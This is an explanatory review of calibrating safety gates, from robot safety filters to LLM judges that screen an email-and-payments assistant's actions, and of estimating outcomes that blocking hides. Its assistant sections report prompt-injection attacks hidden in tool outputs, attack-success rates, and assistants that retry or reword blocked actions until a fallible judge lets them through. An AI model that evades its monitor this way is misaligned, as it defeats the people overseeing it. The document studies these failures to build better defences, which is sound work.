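In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) use recent camera images to predict the probability that a system will be safe a given number of frames later. They tested their predictors on a simulated racing car, a simulated pole balanced on a cart, and a small physical car. Some predictors compute this probability directly from the images. Others use one network, called a *world model*, to forecast future observations and a second network to classify the forecast as safe or unsafe.

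Calibration helped under familiar conditions. It cut ECE from 0.072 to 0.008 for a direct predictor forecasting 60 frames ahead on the racing car. On the physical car at 90 frames, ECE fell from 0.280 to 0.075 and the Brier score fell from 0.268 to 0.216.

The world model also creates a shift, because its forecasts can look different from real images. For the racing car, the judging network misclassified 0.4% of unsafe images as safe under normal conditions, but 53% on heavily distorted forecasts. To reduce this share, the researchers make several altered copies of each image, such as by rotating it or changing its contrast. They then adjust the network slightly, without labels, to make its average prediction over the copies more confident. This cut the share from 53% to 7% for the racing car, from 22% to 17% for the pole and from 18% to 9% for the physical car. But the adjustment makes the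 network more confident whether or not it is right, and the researchers didn't measure the calibration of the adjusted probabilities.

Mao and colleagues also put a conformal bound on the calibration error in each bin. The bounds averaged 4 to 9 percentage points and held for at least 96% of test errors on average. They apply to the average over a group of similar cases, not to a single prediction. Each bin's interval width is fixed in advance, so a confident mistake in new conditions would get the same interval as a confident correct prediction, although the researchers expect unfamiliar situations to produce wider intervals.

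World models can also make dangerous actions look safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car whose world model was trained on data that never showed the car entering one of two danger zones. The model predicted that a car driving into that zone would jump to a safe place, so a gate that relied on this prediction would have allowed the action.

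Their remedy is to train several networks to predict the next state, each with its own estimate of random noise. The score is the entropy of the networks' combined prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. It is zero if all the networks predict the same noisy outcome and high if they predict different ones. The software treats high-scoring states as failures to avoid, just like known dangers, and switches to a safer policy before the robot reaches them.

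The threshold for this score comes from familiar data alone, so the guarantee limits only how often the software flags familiar transitions, as with the robot alarms. The software can still miss unfamiliar transitions if the networks' predictions agree. Seo and colleagues report that the method prevented failures in three camera-based tasks, including a game of Jenga with a robot arm.

A gate can also cause a shift by intervening. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) use a gate that switches from an ordinary controller to a learned safe one when an estimated safety margin gets too small. They use recorded states to measure how much the estimate overstates the margin the safe controller achieves, and subtract a conformal bound on this error. But the corrected gate switches at different moments, so the system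 reaches different states from those in the calibration set. They therefore record new runs with the corrected gate and calibrate again on the smallest safety margin in each run. If engineers later change the threshold or either controller, they have to record these runs again.

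## An email and payments assistant: when blocking changes later behaviour

A safety filter that takes over from a controller changes which states the machine reaches. A gate on an AI assistant can cause a larger change, because the assistant may respond to a block by trying something else. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that sends emails and transfers money for a user under three policies. It must never email private data to anyone outside an approved list, never transfer more than a daily limit to any one recipient, and never send anything after the user revokes its access.

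Software can check the last two policies exactly, with a running total for each recipient and a record of whether the user has revoked access. It is harder to decide whether an email contains private data, so a second language model, the *judge*, rates each proposed action from 0 (clearly safe) to 100 (clearly a violation). The gate blocks actions at or above a threshold. This score doesn't measure the assistant's doubt about its own answer, since the assistant could be confident in an email that leaks a passport number. The calibration problem is still the same, but uses labelled actions instead of recorded failures.

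### Identical records, different results

Ray proves that records from ungated runs can't determine how a gate will perform. The proof uses two systems that each propose two actions per complete run, or *episode*. The first action is harmful with probability *q*, and if it isn't blocked, the second is always harmless. The judge gives every action the same score. The systems differ only in what they propose after a block. System A proposes a harmless action, while system B proposes one that is harmful with probability *p*. Nothing is blocked without a gate, so the two systems produce identical records.

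With *q* = 10% and *p* = 30%, these are the shares of episodes in which harm occurs:

| Gate | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Blocks the first action only | 0% | 30% |
| Blocks both actions | 0% | 0% |

Blocking the first action makes A safe but triples the harm from B. To prevent all harm, a gate has to block an average of 0.9 harmless actions per episode in A and 1.6 in B.

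In another of Ray's examples, the judge's score carries some information. The first action gets a high score in 40% of episodes, and 80% of those actions are harmful. The other first actions get a low score, and 20% of them are harmful. An allowed action ends the episode, while a blocked one leads to a single retry, which always gets a low score. After a high-scoring first action, 60% of retries are harmful, compared with 2% after a low-scoring one.

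A gate that blocks high-scoring actions cuts harmful episodes from 44% to 36%. An engineer using ungated records would expect a drop to 12%, but the gate lets every retry through. The same low score means a 20% chance of harm for a first action and 60% for a retry after a high-scoring action, so the calibration map needs the action history as an input.

Suppose the designer wants harm in at most 5% of episodes. The best gate that stores the first score blocks an average of 0.55 harmless actions per episode. It always blocks the retry after a high-scoring action and never blocks the retry after a low-scoring one. The best gate that uses only the current score and the step number blocks 0.86, and the best one that applies the same rule at both steps blocks 1.14.

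### Judges on a fixed list and in a running assistant

Ray compared 23 judges on the same 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. Of these, 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were malicious goals that an attacker might hide in a web page or email. The judges' AUROCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, and larger models weren't consistently better. None was clearly better than Gemma-2-9B, a small open model with an AUROC of 0.81, but the test would often have missed differences smaller than about 0.1.

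Ray then set a threshold for each judge on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half, repeating this for 500 random splits. With a 5% limit on missed violations, all 23 gates blocked everything, because setting a threshold for that limit requires at least 19 violations, and half of the 35 violations is too few. With a 10% limit, Gemma's gate missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the harmless requests.

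The instructions also lacked context that a judge may need. In a separate test, Ray paired identical tool calls, varying only whether the instruction came from the user or from text that a tool had returned. A seven-billion-parameter judge scored the unauthorized call higher in nearly all pairs, but a three-billion-parameter judge gave both calls the same score in 108 of 123 pairs.

To measure the effect of blocking, Ray ran a small open model as the assistant, with malicious instructions hidden in the tools' outputs. There were 949 episodes per condition:

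| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7B judge, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3B judge, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The gate with the 3B judge stopped most attacks, partly because it blocked most calls. If each attack depended on a single call, blocking the same share of calls at random in each group of tasks would have left about 14 successful attacks. In the office tasks, where no attack ever succeeded, this gate blocked 85% of calls and lowered task completion from 26% to 16%. With the 7B judge, successful attacks fell from 45 to 30, which could be due to chance.

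Ray also repeated 389 episodes with and without each gate, matching them by task and attack. With the 3B judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and five succeeded only with it. With the 7B judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changes what the assistant does next, but some of them may be due to random variation. Ray ran three groups of tasks twice without a gate, and 45 attacks succeeded in the first run and 38 in the second, so at least seven outcomes changed without any gate. Matching two ungated runs in the same way would show how many such changes to expect.

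*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from tests of a gate with fixed rules on customer service agents. When the refusal message stated only that the call had not run, the agents made 983 blocked calls for 620 distinct actions. When the message also named the broken rule and gave a hint, they made 719 blocked calls for 526 distinct actions. The share of denied actions that they later completed properly, for example after getting the customer's consent, rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. The wording of the refusal therefore affects the results, so an engineer who changes it needs to run the tests again.

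Repeated attempts can't get past a rule that the software checks exactly, but a fallible judge is more likely to let a harmful email through if the assistant keeps rewording it. If the judge misses 10% of harmful emails and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of five attempts gets through is 41%. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a gate that limits the number of retries, then blocks the call permanently and alerts a human.

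### Limiting harm over a whole episode

Suppose the assistant takes up to *H* steps per episode and the designer wants harmful actions to get through in at most a fraction *a* of episodes. Ray gives two ways to set the threshold, both based on conformal risk control.

One is to divide the tolerated risk equally between the steps, so that the gate may miss each harmful action with probability at most *a*/*H*. The chance of at least one miss can't exceed the sum of the chances at each step, so

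$$P(\text{harmful episode}) \le H \times \frac{a}{H} = a .$$

This holds even if the errors at different steps are correlated. The engineer collects the scores of *n* harmful actions, sorts them from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at position

$$k = \left\lfloor (n+1)\,\frac{a}{H} \right\rfloor ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. If *k* is zero, the gate blocks everything. For 20 steps and a 5% limit, each step gets 0.25%, so the engineer needs at least 399 harmful examples for any other threshold. With exactly 399, the threshold is the lowest of their scores, and a single harmful email with a very low score would make the gate block almost every action.

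The engineer can instead calibrate on whole episodes, keeping from each one the lowest score of any harmful action, since that is the action the gate is most likely to miss. The number of steps then no longer matters, so a 5% limit requires only 19 episodes, as it did with failed robot runs. With fewer than 19, the gate again has to block everything.

Episodes without a harmful action also count towards the minimum of 19. If all 19 are harmless, the method produces a gate that never blocks. The guarantee still holds in that case because it is only an average over possible calibration sets. A cautious engineer would want many more than 19 episodes.

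Splitting the risk across steps makes the gate block more harmless actions because it accounts for the possibility of a harmful proposal at every step. In one of Ray's simulations, the scores of harmless and harmful actions follow bell curves whose centers are 2.5 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.96. To miss only 0.25% of harmful actions, the gate must block 62% of harmless ones. If each episode had exactly one harmful proposal, a miss rate of 5% would be enough, and the gate would block only 20% of harmless actions.

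The first method assumes that new harmful actions are exchangeable with those in the calibration set, and the second assumes the same of whole episodes. Blocking can break either assumption because ungated episodes contain no retries, and in Ray's example the harmful retries score lower than most harmful first actions. A threshold set from ungated records could therefore miss far more than the intended share.

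Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, suggest starting with the strictest gate and loosening it in stages. Before each change, they estimate the loss at the new threshold from data collected at the current one, then add a margin for sampling error and another for changes in behavior, which grows with the size of the step. If the limit is 5%, the estimated loss 2% and the sampling margin 1%, that leaves two percentage points for changes in behavior. This works if behavior changes gradually with the threshold and the engineer can bound how fast. An assistant that suddenly finds a way around the gate would violate that assumption. The engineer also has to know what would have happened in the cases the gate stopped.

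### Outcomes that nobody sees

A reviewer can read a blocked email and check whether it contains private data. But for many payments, the failure is a later event, such as a cardholder reporting fraud. If the gate blocks the payment, nobody finds out whether that event would have happened.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the same difficulty with bail decisions, where researchers can see whether a defendant returns to court only if the judge releases them. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls comparing an AI system with a lender's loan officers. When the system and an officer disagreed, repayment records showed which was right only if the officer had approved the loan, because refused loans had no repayment records.

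If a gate uses only a score and a fixed threshold, the calibration map stays correct below the threshold and gets no new data above it. The bias appears when an engineer fits a map for a new score, because cases with the same new score include some that the old gate accepted and some that it blocked.

Suppose 200 payments get the same new score. The old gate accepted 100 of them, and six failed. It blocked the other 100, of which 50 would have failed. The true failure rate is 56 in 200, or 28%, but the recorded rate is 6% because it covers only the accepted payments. A new gate that relies on the recorded rate and has a threshold of 25% would accept all such payments when it should stop them.

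### Audits and reweighting

The engineer can restore the estimate by letting a random tenth of the blocked payments through. Each of these audited payments then represents ten blocked ones:

| Old gate's decision | Outcomes seen | Failures | Weight | Weighted payments | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 100 | 6 | 1 | 100 | 6 |
| Blocked, then audited | 10 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 50 |
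| Total | 110 | 11 | | 200 | 56 |

The weighted rate is 56 in 200, or 28%, which is the correct rate. Adding the audited payments without weights would give 11 in 110, or 10%. But the weighted estimate is imprecise. If three of the ten audited payments had failed instead of five, it would be 18%, and the gate would make the opposite decision. The five failures are also real losses. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) treats the choice of how many cases to accept as a balance between such losses and the value of what the accepted cases reveal.

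The payments company Stripe used this method for its fraud model. Manapat said in a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, that a model trained the same way a year after the first looked much worse because the first had been blocking payments in the meantime. The simplest remedy was to let through 5% of the payments the model would have blocked and give each a weight of 20.

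Manapat recommends auditing more often near the threshold, where the outcome is most uncertain, and very rarely at the highest scores. But a payment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of going through gets a weight of 10,000, so Stripe's rolling 90-day estimates jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the window.

Reweighting depends on two conditions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact estimates only when recorded information fully explains which outcomes are missing and every kind of case has some chance of being observed. A loan officer who relies on an unrecorded impression of the applicant violates the first condition, and a gate that always blocks high scores violates the second. Random audits satisfy both because the engineer chooses the probability of auditing each case.

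Gates that update their thresholds as outcomes arrive need the same correction. *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (Qiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that such methods can keep the average error on target for the actions taken while failing badly for rarely chosen actions. In one simulation, where an action's probability of being chosen could be as low as 0.1%, prediction sets meant to contain the outcome 90% of the time did so only about 42% of the time for the action where they performed worst. The paper's correction weights each observed error in the same way as an audited payment, and it needs more data when the actions are rarer.

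### When an audit is too dangerous

Private data emailed to a stranger can't be recalled the way a bank can refund a small payment. Audits also use up the risk budget. If the gate lets a random 5% of blocked actions through, it misses at least 5% of harmful actions, which is 20 times the 0.25% allowed per step in the 20-step example. To stay within that limit, the gate can audit at most one blocked action in 400, even if the judge never makes a mistake.

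For the private-data policy, human review can replace the audit, because a reviewer can label a blocked email without sending it. Reviewers also need to read a random sample of the emails the gate allowed, since a leak may go unnoticed. The engineer then weights each label by one over the email's chance of being reviewed, as with audited payments.

Review is less reliable when the outcome hasn't happened yet. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' judgments of what would have happened to patients whose chance of recovery is unknown because of how they were treated. It evaluates these cases separately from those with known outcomes, because the experts may be wrong.

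Without audits or reliable reviewers, the engineer can only calculate bounds, by assuming either that none of the blocked cases would have failed or that all of them would. For the 200 payments, the failure rate is between 3% and 53%, so the engineer can't tell whether it is above the 25% threshold. D'Amour explains that the uncertainty is proportional to the share of cases that the old system refused and the new one would accept. A new gate that is only slightly more permissive therefore has much narrower bounds.

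Auditing single actions also doesn't show how the assistant would behave under a different gate. Manapat points out that a fraudster whose card is declined may try again several times, so the attempts aren't independent. Manapat therefore recommends allowing or blocking all the attempts in a payment session together. The equivalent for an assistant is to randomly assign each whole episode to one of the two gates, in a test environment where its emails and transfers have no real effect.
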